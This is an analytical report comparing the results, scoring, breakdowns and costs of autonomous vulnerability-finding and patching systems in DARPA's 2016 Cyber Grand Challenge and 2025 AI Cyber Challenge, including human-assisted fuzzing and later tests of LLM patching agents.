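*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that Mayhem, built by Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. The paper counts each bug only under the technique that finally triggered it, though symbolic execution had often first reached a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer.

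### Scores that a dead machine could have matched

The final scores say little about how good the machines were. A machine that did nothing would have come third, according to an analysis of DARPA's raw data by fuzzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*. The published scores are 100 times those given by the formula described earlier, so an idle machine would have earned 200 points for each program in a quiet round and 100 if a rival broke in. Adding up the programs in play in each of the 96 rounds gives 1,422 chances to score. fuzzyll's total for the idle machine implies that at least one attack succeeded in 259 of them:

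$$200 \times 1422 - 100 \times 259 = 258{,}500$$

For 82% of the time that a program was in play, no machine was breaking into any rival's copy of it. Only Mayhem and Xandra outscored the idle machine. Mayhem beat it by 4.5% and scored 47% of the 568,800 points that a perfect machine could have earned.

The calculation assumes that an attack would have worked on the idle machine only in rounds when it worked on another team's machine. Team Shellphish assumed, more harshly, that once an attack on a program had succeeded, the idle machine would have kept losing points on that program until DARPA withdrew it. The idle machine would still have come third, with 255,678 points. Shellphish remarked that its members could have taken the year off and still won the same $750,000.

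fuzzyll did not blame the design of the game, and thought the result reflected how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. That is mostly right, though the scoring mattered too, since an idle machine would have scored nothing in the qualifying event. Mayhem benefited from the more generous formula in the final, where it stopped playing for most of the second half and still won.

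### Patches that cost more than they saved

Walker said at a press conference that the machines produced 421 replacement programs (Kerner, 2016, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*). Galactica submitted 108 and Mechanical Phish 107, together just over half of the total, while Mayhem patched only ten programs.

Mechanical Phish wrote patches for 78 of the 82 programs but had to withdraw 17 of them (22%), ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down too much. The failure rate had been under 2% in Shellphish's tests on older programs, so the team had decided that the machine did not need to test its patches for speed or function during the game.

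Shellphish had also told the machine to patch nearly everything, because it expected rivals to break into about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that had crashed in the qualifying event. The true share was 24%. The team later calculated that the machine would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and won with 271,506 if it had patched each program only after launching its own attack on it. Shellphish concedes that every team can find a better policy with hindsight.

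Luck also affected the ranking. In the first round of each new program, before anyone could have patched it, all seven machines should have had the same availability score. But Mechanical Phish averaged 0.982 and Jima 0.999, apparently because of noise in DARPA's measurements. Shellphish calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams would have made a difference of 3.2%. Third and fourth place were 1.1% apart, and a 3.2% difference could have changed every team's place except Mayhem's.

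### Mayhem against human teams

On 5 August, the organisers of the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest invited Mayhem to play against 14 human teams over roughly the next 48 hours. Walker said in DARPA's announcement that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, according to the official table from Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS, 2016). The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), had 113,555. These are corrected scores. The organisers had promised some teams that the system would run each PoV again in later rounds, but found at the conference that it had not, so they rescored the whole game.

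Mayhem was not always last. The organisers say it pulled ahead of human teams many times, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days. Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, made the more modest claim that it was sometimes second or third from last.

The organisers had redesigned their contest to suit the machine. In a normal year, each team defended a server that it controlled and that ran many kinds of software. In 2016, as Legitimate Business Syndicate explained beforehand, every program ran on DECREE, and teams uploaded their patches and PoVs to a scoring system instead of installing or launching anything themselves. Every team could use the same programming interface as the machines in DARPA's final, and people could also use an easier one with the same features. Patching a program again meant a round of downtime, and rivals could download the patch.

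All this suited Mayhem, but the choice of programs did not. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast produced by ForAllSecure, Tyler, a member of both the Mayhem team and PPP, estimates that the contest had a dozen programs or fewer, all of them very hard. The Cyber Grand Challenge final had 82, most of them easier. A machine can search dozens of programs at once, but this helps much less when there are only a dozen and a roomful of experts can spend two days on them.

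### What went wrong with the data

Mayhem also had technical problems unrelated to its ability to analyse programs. Tyler says DARPA was so worried about leaks that it did not let LegitBS use the software that had run the final. LegitBS had to write its own version, meant to behave the same way, and had little chance to test it with Mayhem.

The worst difference was in the recordings of network traffic that teams received in both contests. Rebert says that many successful attacks come from studying what other teams send. In the DEF CON version, the sender and receiver labels were swapped, so an attack on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem. The people on PPP noticed this and mentally switched the labels back, but Mayhem could not detect the error because its makers had not designed it to look for mistakes in the rules of the game.

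Rebert spent much of one night during the contest fixing it. Mayhem then analysed all the traffic it had received and found a few more crashes. Rebert thought this was significant because there were so few programs, and took it as a lesson in "the value of having people in the loop".

Tyler says the DEF CON organisers "loosen the rules a bit" and let some people work on the Mayhem team. Rebert says they mostly sat there and made sure the machine ran smoothly. Legitimate Business Syndicate nevertheless congratulated Mayhem as the first "autonomous computer system" to play in the contest. That description is fair for most of what Mayhem did, but under DARPA's standard for the final, nobody could have made Rebert's repair. The looser standard of the qualifying event might have allowed it, since Rebert could have spotted the reversed labels without studying the challenge programs.

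No one knows how much the reversed labels hurt Mayhem's score. Ned, another member of both teams, said the contest never showed clearly how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. The people making these excuses built the machine, but they also say openly that it did badly. Mayhem finished only 1,321 points behind 14th place, so with correct data from the start it could well have beaten a team or two, but it was over 41,000 points behind PPP.

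### Machines on the human side

The human teams also used automation. PPP had written tools to automate some of its analysis, including a small fuzzing system that one member, Eyre, compared to a less extensive Mayhem. Another team used its own machine from DARPA's final alongside its human players and, according to Vamosi, finished tenth. The official table lists Shellphish in tenth place, so the machine was almost certainly Mechanical Phish.

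Human teams also used Mayhem's patches. Every patch was public, so a team could copy a rival's instead of writing its own, but the rival might have hidden a back door in it. PPP's members knew that Mayhem did not add back doors, so they sometimes used its patch when it looked good, and they saw other teams do the same. Some of the points that human teams earned for defence therefore came partly from Mayhem's patches.

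In at least one case, Mayhem outdid the experts. A program had a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the permitted memory. PPP's members could crash the program with it but did not see how to take control. George Hotz, famous since his teens for unlocking the iPhone, was working on the problem for PPP when Mayhem's attack arrived. Tyler explains that the zero byte changed the end of a stored address, so the program later restored its saved variables from the wrong place. The scrambled variables created a new weakness, which the attack used to take control.

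Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, concludes from this that people are better at abstraction, intuition and inventing new kinds of attack, while machines are better at precision, brute force and scale. The zero-byte attack fits this view, because finding it required keeping exact track of a complicated program state. But it is one example from a contest the machine lost, and Brumley had a company to promote.

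The tenth place of Shellphish, the hybrid team, is also hard to interpret. It beat Mayhem by 6,000 points, but it was a strong human team anyway, and nobody knows where it would have finished without its machine. Rebert recognized that when a hybrid does well, it is hard to tell whether the people or the system are responsible.

### An experiment with 300 amateurs

At DEF CON, Shellphish's members noticed that when people suggested inputs to a machine, the results were "surprisingly good". *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) describes their later test of a version of Mechanical Phish that could ask people for help when it got stuck. They ran it on the same programs with and without that help.

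The programs came from the 250 that DARPA had commissioned for the Cyber Grand Challenge. The researchers kept the 85 that a person could use by typing text, including games, databases and a pizza-ordering system. They left out programs that communicated in raw bytes, because a person could not have made sense of them.

Almost all the helpers were amateurs. Just over 300 were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who needed no knowledge of computer science. Five more were computer science students who could program but had no experience analysing programs for flaws, and they worked on a random sample of 23 programs. The researchers spent about $2,000 on Mechanical Turk across all their experiments and collected 21,268 different inputs, at roughly nine cents each.

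The machine decided when to ask for help and what to do with the answers. The helpers' only task was to use a program in a way that made it run code nobody had reached before. They did not have to find a flaw or know what one was.

Each helper saw a short description of the program, examples of earlier sessions and a window for typing. The machine also offered suggestions, which it based on words in the code that the program compared with the user's input and on messages that the program could print but had not yet printed. In the paper's example, a game of rock, paper, scissors, the machine suggests the words "lizard" and "spock" and offers a bonus for making the game print "YOU WIN!!!". With these aids, helpers produced about twice as many useful inputs for programs whose purpose was easy to follow, and nearly three times as many for the others.

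The inputs then went back to the fuzzer as seeds. Without help, Mechanical Phish's fuzzer started from the single word "fuzz" and varied it. Symbolic execution could make only small changes to a path the fuzzer had already found. A person who understood that a program was a game could try to win it and reach code that small changes would have missed.

### How much the helpers added

The researchers ran six versions of the system. They counted how many programs each version found a crash in and measured how much of the programs' code it ran.

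| Version | Programs crashed, of 85 | Median share of code run |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Workers and students alone | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and helpers | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and helpers | 56 | 53% |

The fourth version, Mechanical Phish as it normally ran, is the unassisted baseline. Human help raised its result from 36 programs to 56, an increase of 55%.

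The helpers could not have done this alone. The workers explored slightly more of the typical program than the fuzzer did, but never crashed one. They used programs sensibly, which rarely triggers a memory error. The fuzzer then corrupted their inputs. The only flaw people found on their own was in a small calculator, which the students crashed by creating a variable with a blank name.

Amateur helpers improved the fuzzer's results more than symbolic execution did. Symbolic execution alone added 8 programs to the fuzzer's total, and the helpers alone added 20. Using both added 28, the sum of the two, which suggests that they mostly helped with different programs.

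The researchers had sorted the programs by whether a person could follow what they were doing and whether using them took technical knowledge. All the gains over the baseline came from the 75 programs that a person could follow, where the count rose from 31 to 51. On the other ten, such as compression tools, it stayed at five. Of those 75 programs, the count rose by 9 in the 39 that took no technical knowledge and by 11 in the 36 that did, although the researchers had expected amateurs to do best on programs that took none.

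One of those 36 was a database with its own query language. The workers combined the suggested keywords into valid commands and reached 55.5% of the code. The automatic methods reached 12.1%, because they mostly produced invalid commands. In the pizza program, a customer had to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. People reached 52% of its code and the automatic methods 19%.

Human input could help the fuzzer find a flaw even when it didn't reach more code. One program stored song lyrics and rejected certain gloomy words, using a quick check and then a more careful one. A user could overflow its memory by entering enough words that failed the first check but passed the second, such as misspellings. The program printed a depressing message when it started, which prompted the workers to type gloomy words, while symbolic execution produced gibberish. Both sets of inputs reached about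 the same amount of code, but when the researchers ran the fuzzer for an hour from each set, it found the flaw only when it started from the workers' inputs.

### What the experiment settles and what it leaves open

This experiment isolates the effect of human help much better than the DEF CON match did. At DEF CON, the teams differed in skill, tools and data, and they could copy each other's patches. In the experiment, the machine and the programs stayed the same, and the helpers could contribute only inputs. The researchers also tested the helpers alone, so they could tell that the gain came from the combination, which answers Rebert's question for this task.

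This was also exactly the kind of help that DARPA had banned, since everything the helpers contributed came from using the challenge programs. The result therefore shows roughly how much the ban limited a 2016 machine's ability to find flaws. In these programs, the machine missed 20 flaws that it could have found with cheap, unskilled help.

The ban could have made a larger or smaller difference in a real contest. The 85 programs were about a third of DARPA's collection, and the researchers had chosen them because people could use them. On the other two thirds, amateurs might have added very little. The helpers also read descriptions written by the programs' authors, which the machines in the contest did not have, and some of the gain may have come from these. The researchers did not test helpers without the descriptions, so the experiment does not show how much.

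The experiment provides almost no evidence about expert help. Five students supplied 115 inputs, too few to affect the typical result, and no professional took part. An expert could have done far more than suggest inputs. For instance, an expert could have turned crashes into working attacks, the step where Mechanical Phish had lost most of its opportunities in the final. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues propose that people could also check patches, but they tested help only with finding crashes. They did not measure whether help would have improved a machine's attacks, its patches or its decisions about when to patch, which alone had kept Shellphish out of first place in the final.

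The experiment also does not show how fast such help would be. To save money, the researchers stored the workers' answers and reused them in later runs, so the machine did not always have to wait for a person. A crowd of strangers might have kept up with the pace of the final, but nobody has tested this.

Each version's count also seems to come from a single run, and fuzzing involves chance, so a repeat might give a somewhat different count. The increase from 36 programs to 56 is probably too large to be luck, but smaller differences, such as the eight programs that symbolic execution added, are less certain.

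## What did the AI Cyber Challenge systems find and fix alone?

### The semifinal

In the August 2024 semifinal, nearly 40 machines worked on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA (2024) reported that together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, 11 in C and four in Java. lkmidas, in *Two-year Recap*, puts the number of planted flaws at 59, so the machines found 37% and patched 25%. Team Atlanta's machine also found a real bug in SQLite3. Only 42-b3yond-6ug's machine found a flaw in the Linux kernel. It failed completely on one or two other challenges, which the team traced to build errors it had never tested for. The results probably understate what the machines could do, since each ran only once, on a small budget and with no practice round.

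### Standings in the final

In the much larger final, the seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges. These contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA counts all 63 as planted, although a few were real flaws that the organisers found while preparing the challenges.

The table gives each team's points after the accuracy penalty, from Zhang and colleagues.

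| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

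Team Atlanta's machine, Atlantis, won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up and led in every category except SARIF reports. The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. 42-b3yond-6ug's machine was second best at proving flaws and best at assessing SARIF reports, but it came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches. Theori's machine finished behind the runner-up, although it earned slightly more for patches and more for Java PoVs than any other machine.

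Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect a breakdown or a poor strategy as easily as a lack of ability, and that the records cannot show which. A high score is more informative about a machine's ability, because no machine could have earned one without finding and fixing flaws.

The results for SARIF reports were weak. The two best machines classified ten and nine of the 13 reports correctly, little better than if they had marked every one as true. Trail of Bits' machine classified only one report. Its makers programmed it to answer only when it had a PoV that matched the report, so it could never mark a report as false. Bundling went much better, with 91 of 99 bundles accurate. Seven of the eight failures came from bad patches and one from a real mismatch.

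### Flaws found and patched

DARPA reported that the seven machines together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. It had first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the figure. In the corrected release, DARPA mistakenly states that the machines patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 80% of the 54 they found, which is 68% of all 63.

DARPA contrasts the 86% with the semifinal's 37%. The machines had improved, but their task had also become easier. The organisers had dropped the Linux kernel, adopted a standard build system and given most challenges a code change as a clue. The teams had also held practice rounds, and by lkmidas's estimate their budgets were hundreds of times larger. Nobody ran the 2024 machines on the 2025 challenges, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from better machines.

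The totals also combine the results of seven systems, which the next table shows separately. The numbers of accurate submissions are calculated from the counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. They probably include some zero-days, which also earned points.

| Team | Accurate PoVs | Accurate patches | Patch accuracy | Total spending | Spending per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
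| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 of 37 | 84% | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 of 24 | 79% | $39,600 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 of 63 | 32% | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 of 60 | 23% | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 of 11 | 100% | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 of 4 | 75% | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Atlantis, the winner, found at least 11 fewer flaws than the seven systems did together, and it patched at least 12 fewer. Someone who installed only Atlantis should expect results closer to its individual counts than to DARPA's totals.

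### Zero-days

The machines also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the programme manager, showed at the awards, reports that all 11 patches were for Java and that the machines wrote three of them without a PoV. One of the C flaws was in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers. The systemd maintainers had found and fixed that flaw at about the same time.

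Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Neither they nor DARPA explain why this differs from DARPA's earlier count. The earlier count was probably incomplete, because DARPA announced it while still reporting the flaws to maintainers and, according to Carney's slide, more information would follow. The later list has ten flaws in C and 15 in Java. Four of those in C are signed integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. DARPA counted exactly four fewer flaws in C, so it may have left these out as too minor, but that is a guess. The later count is the better one to use because it comes from the full competition database and each flaw is listed.

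Most of the Java zero-days made a program run out of memory or nest its function calls too deeply. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a program, but not normally to take control of it. The list for C includes potentially more serious errors, such as buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark. Neither source rates how dangerous the flaws were.

Finding zero-days is good evidence that the systems could do more than recognise imitations of old flaws, because no one had published information about the zero-days. But they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained.

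### What the results cost

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides define it more narrowly as the average cost per success, counting each PoV, patch, SARIF judgment or bundle as a success. One repaired flaw could therefore count as three or four successes.

The figure seems low even by that definition. At $152 each, the total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues, who left out duplicates, counted only about 430 accurate submissions, or roughly $830 each. DARPA most likely included duplicates, since Lacrosse's machine alone produced more than 1,200 of them.

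DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. But a company normally pays only once for each new flaw, so the cost per distinct flaw is a fairer comparison. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the machines patched gives about $8,300 each, though this overstates the cost because seven machines were repeating one another's work. The figures for single machines, which start at $1,600, are probably the most useful. None of them includes the salaries of the people who built the machines.

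Together, the teams spent about 38% of the $945,000 available to them. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model budget, and spent far more overall than any other team. Trail of Bits was the only team to spend more on language models than on computing.

Teams that spent more on language models generally finished higher, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. Trail of Bits took this as a sign that they are "money well-spent". That may well be true, but a system that breaks down also stops spending, so some may have spent little because they failed. The same problem affects comparisons of cost between teams.

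### A comparison with simpler techniques

Zhang and colleagues ran some simpler techniques in the laboratory on the same 63 flaws, because scores alone cannot show whether the machines did anything that ordinary tools could not.

Plain parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer share their results without a language model, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The fuzzer ran on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours and stopping early if it found every flaw planted there. The total counts any flaw found in at least one of three runs.

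Claude Code and the simple agent from Team Atlanta's machine were tested on patching. Each agent received the organisers' proof of vulnerability and the crash report for every flaw, and had up to three attempts in each of three runs. Manual review showed that the simple agent had correctly fixed 31 flaws and Claude Code 33. Between them, they fixed 36 different flaws.

Combined with DARPA's totals, these results show how far the machines and the simpler techniques overlapped.

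| Planted flaws | Both succeeded | Only the competing machines | Only the simpler techniques | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 32 | 22 | 2 | 7 |
| Patching | 27 | 16 | 9 | 11 |

So a single ordinary technique could find about half of the flaws. The organisers had partly intended this. Their notes show that they planted mostly easy-to-find flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks, to test patching and crash sorting there. Some flaws were also easy to fix. A few were back doors like those in capture-the-flag games, labelled with the word "flag", and the machine only had to delete them.

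### What the machines added to fuzzing

The 22 flaws that only the machines found, 15 of them in delta scans, are the best evidence of progress since 2016. Six of the seven machines each found between 7 and 16 of them, so the advantage did not depend on one team.

The systems improved on plain fuzzing most in Java. Plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where programs often require highly structured input such as XML. The systems found another 14 in Java and eight in C. Triggering one flaw in PDFBox required a PDF containing a particular kind of form, and triggering one in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, required a valid spreadsheet. Random changes to a file almost never produce such files. A language model can read the code that parses the format and write a short program that builds a suitable file.

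To reach other flaws, an input had to survive compression, URL encoding or the conversion of unusual characters to standard ones, or satisfy an equation. In two of the curl flaws, the program selected which function to call only as it ran, so simple analysis could not trace the route to the faulty code, but the systems still found a way to reach it.

In the 2017 experiment with Mechanical Phish, amateurs supplied this kind of help by typing valid database commands and pizza orders. By 2025, language models could do much of this work without a person. The two experiments used different programs, so they don't show whether a model helps as much as a person.

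Zhang and colleagues credit most of the gain to language models. They point out that three teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing, and that all three machines found flaws the laboratory fuzzer had missed. This evidence is persuasive but indirect, because nobody reran the machines with the models switched off. The machine from 42-b3yond-6ug also found at least seven of the 22, although it used models only in supporting roles such as writing seeds. Better starting inputs may therefore explain part of the gain.

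Seven flaws were missed by both the machines and the fuzzer. Two were in curl and required an input that would still be right after several cryptographic steps. Language models tend to make a small error somewhere in such a chain, and one error spoils the result. Most of the others involved a PDFBox harness with six planted flaws that exhausted time or memory. Once a fuzzer hit an easy one, it kept hitting it and never reached the flaws behind it. The crashes also looked so alike that machines mistook different flaws for the same one.

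### Why the comparison is not like for like

Several conditions favoured the simpler techniques. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses with a planted flaw, while the competing systems faced 301 harnesses without being told which ones had one. The patching agents received a working PoV for every flaw, while the competing systems usually had to find their own. The simpler techniques also had three runs, worked on each flaw separately and did not have to divide a budget among challenges.

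The machines had other advantages. The table pools results from seven machines, and some used newer models than the patching agents, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues chose that model because its training data ended in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed. The machines could also use code changes and SARIF reports as clues, and some had private seed collections that the laboratory fuzzer lacked.

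Costs also differed enormously. Claude Code's 33 correct patches required about $120 of model use, less than $4 each. But someone had already found the flaws, and separating the good patches from the bad took a week of a person's time. The contest systems had to check their own patches, and their costs included the search for flaws.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a machine reliably applying the simpler techniques under contest conditions would have finished in the top three. That is plausible, since Trail of Bits came second with 28 accurate PoVs and 19 accurate patches. But reliability was hard to achieve. Most teams already had comparable tools, and many of their machines still broke down or mishandled unusual projects.

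The people who made this comparison include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and employees of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the competition for DARPA. The fuzzer and one of the patching agents came from Team Atlanta's machine, and a gift from the team helped fund the research. The paper's authors had access to records and people that outsiders did not, and they offered every team a chance to review drafts. Their conclusion that simple tools could have done well is also unflattering to the finalists. Still, outsiders cannot fully check the figures until DARPA releases the data.

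### Patches that were wrong

Of the patches that passed the automatic tests in the laboratory, 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's were wrong.

Some of these patches introduced new bugs. One for shadowsocks made part of the program's encoding code unreachable, and one for systemd caused a memory leak. Another, for a Java library that unpacks archives, rewrote links between files when it should only have checked that they were safe. In the web server Mongoose, the crash reports named the wrong file, so the agents patched the files in the reports and left the faulty copy of the code unchanged.

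At least the careful competing machines did better than the laboratory agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the laboratory agents' 38% and 46%, but the figures measure slightly different things. The contest figures cover every inaccurate patch, including any that failed to build, while the laboratory figures cover only patches that had passed the tests, which makes the competing machines look worse than they were. However, the laboratory agents tried to patch all 63 flaws, while a competing machine mostly patched flaws it had found, which may have been easier to fix.

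All 11 of Shellphish's patches were accurate. Its machine fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped. But 11 is a small number, and the team gave up many points by submitting so few.

The machines also fixed 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could. For several of these, the obvious repair would have been incomplete or would have changed what the program did. Three machines repaired some of the five shadowsocks flaws without having proved them, because the flaws repeated the same mistake and a machine that detected it could correct every instance at once.

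Infinite loops were much harder to fix. Four of the flaws that nobody fixed were infinite loops, all in Java. A crash report lists the functions that were running, which gives a patching agent a place to start, but a program that never finishes gives far less information.

### What newer models do with the same flaws

These results reflect the models available in mid-2025. According to Carney's slides, the finalists relied mainly on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Several groups have since tested newer models on the contest's flaws or similar ones, but most of these tests covered only patching.

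The closest comparison is Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of agent and model that were current in February 2026, and read all 630 resulting patches. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. Each new combination ran only once, while the earlier test combined three runs, so the real improvement may be larger.

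About 20% of the best agents' patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong, compared with 38% of Claude Code's in the earlier test and about 40% of the weakest agents'. Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches that had passed. Of these, 55 changed the program's normal behaviour, which was the most common fault, and 38 treated the symptom instead of the cause. The team then had another agent choose among patches from several agents. This usually worked at least as well as relying on the best single agent, and three candidates were enough. Agents can therefore do some, but not yet all, of a reviewer's work.

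The paper *PatchIsland* reports that the patching part of Atlantis repaired 84 of 92 flaws in internal tests but 31 of 43 in the final. *Prism* (2026) reports that a later system, which divides the work among teams of agents, repaired 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. It repaired only 13 of 21 when the fix belonged somewhere the crash report did not mention.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, focused on these difficult cases. They took old flaws from 32 real C and C++ projects, moved them into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent could not reproduce the original developer's fix. On an existing set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own.

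They then gave 213 such tasks to 11 agents. These included the patching systems of the contest's top three teams, running on 2026 models. A patch had to stop many variants of the original crash and leave the program's normal output unchanged. The table compares the three contest systems with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 97.2% | 59.2% |
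| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 29.6% |

Codex, Buttercup and RoboDuck all used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis used it together with Claude Opus 4.8. Codex, a general-purpose agent, did better than the systems that specialists had spent two years building, even though Atlantis had up to four times the budget per task. The specialists had designed their systems for weaker models, and some of the fixed steps that helped in 2025 may now hurt performance.

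The difference between the two columns matters more for autonomy. If Shen and colleagues had checked only the original crash, the agents' success rates would have been 1.83 times as high on average. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

Less is known about how a complete system performs outside the contest. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes software for running the finalists' systems without DARPA's infrastructure, which had tied them to one cloud service. The researchers used a version of Atlantis adapted to this software to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

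## What did it cost that nobody could repair a running system?

Systems broke down during scored runs in both contests, and their makers were not allowed to repair them. The losses ranged from almost nothing for Mayhem, which won in 2016, to most of one team's patch points in 2025.

### Mayhem stops playing

ForAllSecure had programmed Mayhem to send something to its rivals in every round, even if only a fake attack to waste their time. During the 2016 final, the team looked through the data DARPA was distributing and found a round with no traffic from Mayhem. Tyler, a member of the team, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, another ForAllSecure podcast, that the next two rounds had none either.

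The team could still see that the machine was using a lot of power, so Mayhem was evidently computing something. The team asked DARPA to reboot it. DARPA paused the game, audited its own equipment and refused. Walker explained that recovery was only for failures caused by the hardware or by DARPA's game software, and that the audit had found neither and Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game".

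Nobody knows exactly why Mayhem fell behind. The team had kept few logs, since the final would happen only once. Tyler recalls hearing from officials that Mayhem was sending updates for rounds that had already finished, which the game server rejected. Data was apparently arriving faster than Mayhem could process it, so its backlog grew. One of the team's theories is that a failing disk slowed the main database, though DARPA's audit found no such fault. The team had never run a practice game as long as the final, so Ned, another member, suspects a problem that appeared only after many hours. Ned calls it a normal kind of fault, which a team would usually diagnose and fix.

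Accounts of the length of the outage are vague. Zurier reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (2016) that Mayhem crashed more than halfway through the contest. fuzyll puts the idle period at "the last 30 or so rounds", but the round-by-round scores fuzyll extracted from DARPA's data suggest that Mayhem may have been in trouble earlier. A machine lost at least 100 points to downtime when it installed a new patch, and Mayhem lost that much in round 49 and not again until round 95, the last. In the 45 rounds between, it never earned more than a machine that did nothing. It may still have been sending attacks for some of that time, but if so, they earned no visible points.

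The loss in round 95 fits Tyler's memory of a late revival, when Mayhem submitted something about ten rounds out of date and the server accepted it because the program happened to still be in play.

### Why Mayhem still won

By fuzyll's figures, Mayhem led Xandra, the eventual runner-up, by 9,544 points after round 49. Xandra narrowed the gap by only 1,538 points in the remaining 46 rounds, which lasted almost four and a half hours. The other five machines all scored less than Mayhem in those rounds, even though Mayhem was doing little or nothing.

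Rebert gave two reasons: Mayhem had built up a large lead, and a machine that had stopped could still score well because few attacks were succeeding and unpatched programs ran at full speed. Brumley makes a similar point about Mayhem's normal strategy, saying that it could be better to leave a flawed program unpatched if the patch would slow it by more than 5%.

Mayhem probably lost few points to the outage. In the first 38 rounds it earned about 11,900 points more than an idle machine would have, but by the end of that stretch it was no longer outscoring one. In the last 46 rounds, even Xandra beat an idle machine by only 1,266 points. A working Mayhem might have done better than Xandra, but it had much less to gain than the length of the outage suggests. The benefit of a reboot might not have lasted either, since a slow disk would have produced a new backlog.

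### Machines that stopped in 2025

The 2025 final was much less forgiving. It lasted about 15 times as long, and an idle machine earned nothing.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Trail of Bits' machine stopped producing output after the third of the round's seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Their scores stopped rising at the same points, so both machines had almost certainly failed. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the cause of either failure.

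The failures may have made Trail of Bits' and Theori's machines look cheap. These two had the lowest cost per point. Trail of Bits reported a cost of $181 for each point its machine earned, which it called "remarkable efficiency". Theori's machine cost $151 per point and Team Atlanta's $263. But Trail of Bits' and Theori's machines missed most of the last four phases, which contained only nine of the 63 planted flaws. A machine that kept running added to its team's costs on days when there was relatively little to find.

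Lacrosse's machine ran out of resources and crashed after producing 1,200-odd PoVs for a single flaw, although the team had spent only 8% of its computing budget. A restart alone might not have helped for long, since the machine could have flooded itself again.

Team Atlanta's machine, Atlantis, ran to the end but was unavailable on both Apache POI tasks, which contained seven of the 23 planted Java flaws. No team patched any of the seven, so Atlantis probably lost no more than the 14 points available for proving them, plus a little for a SARIF report.

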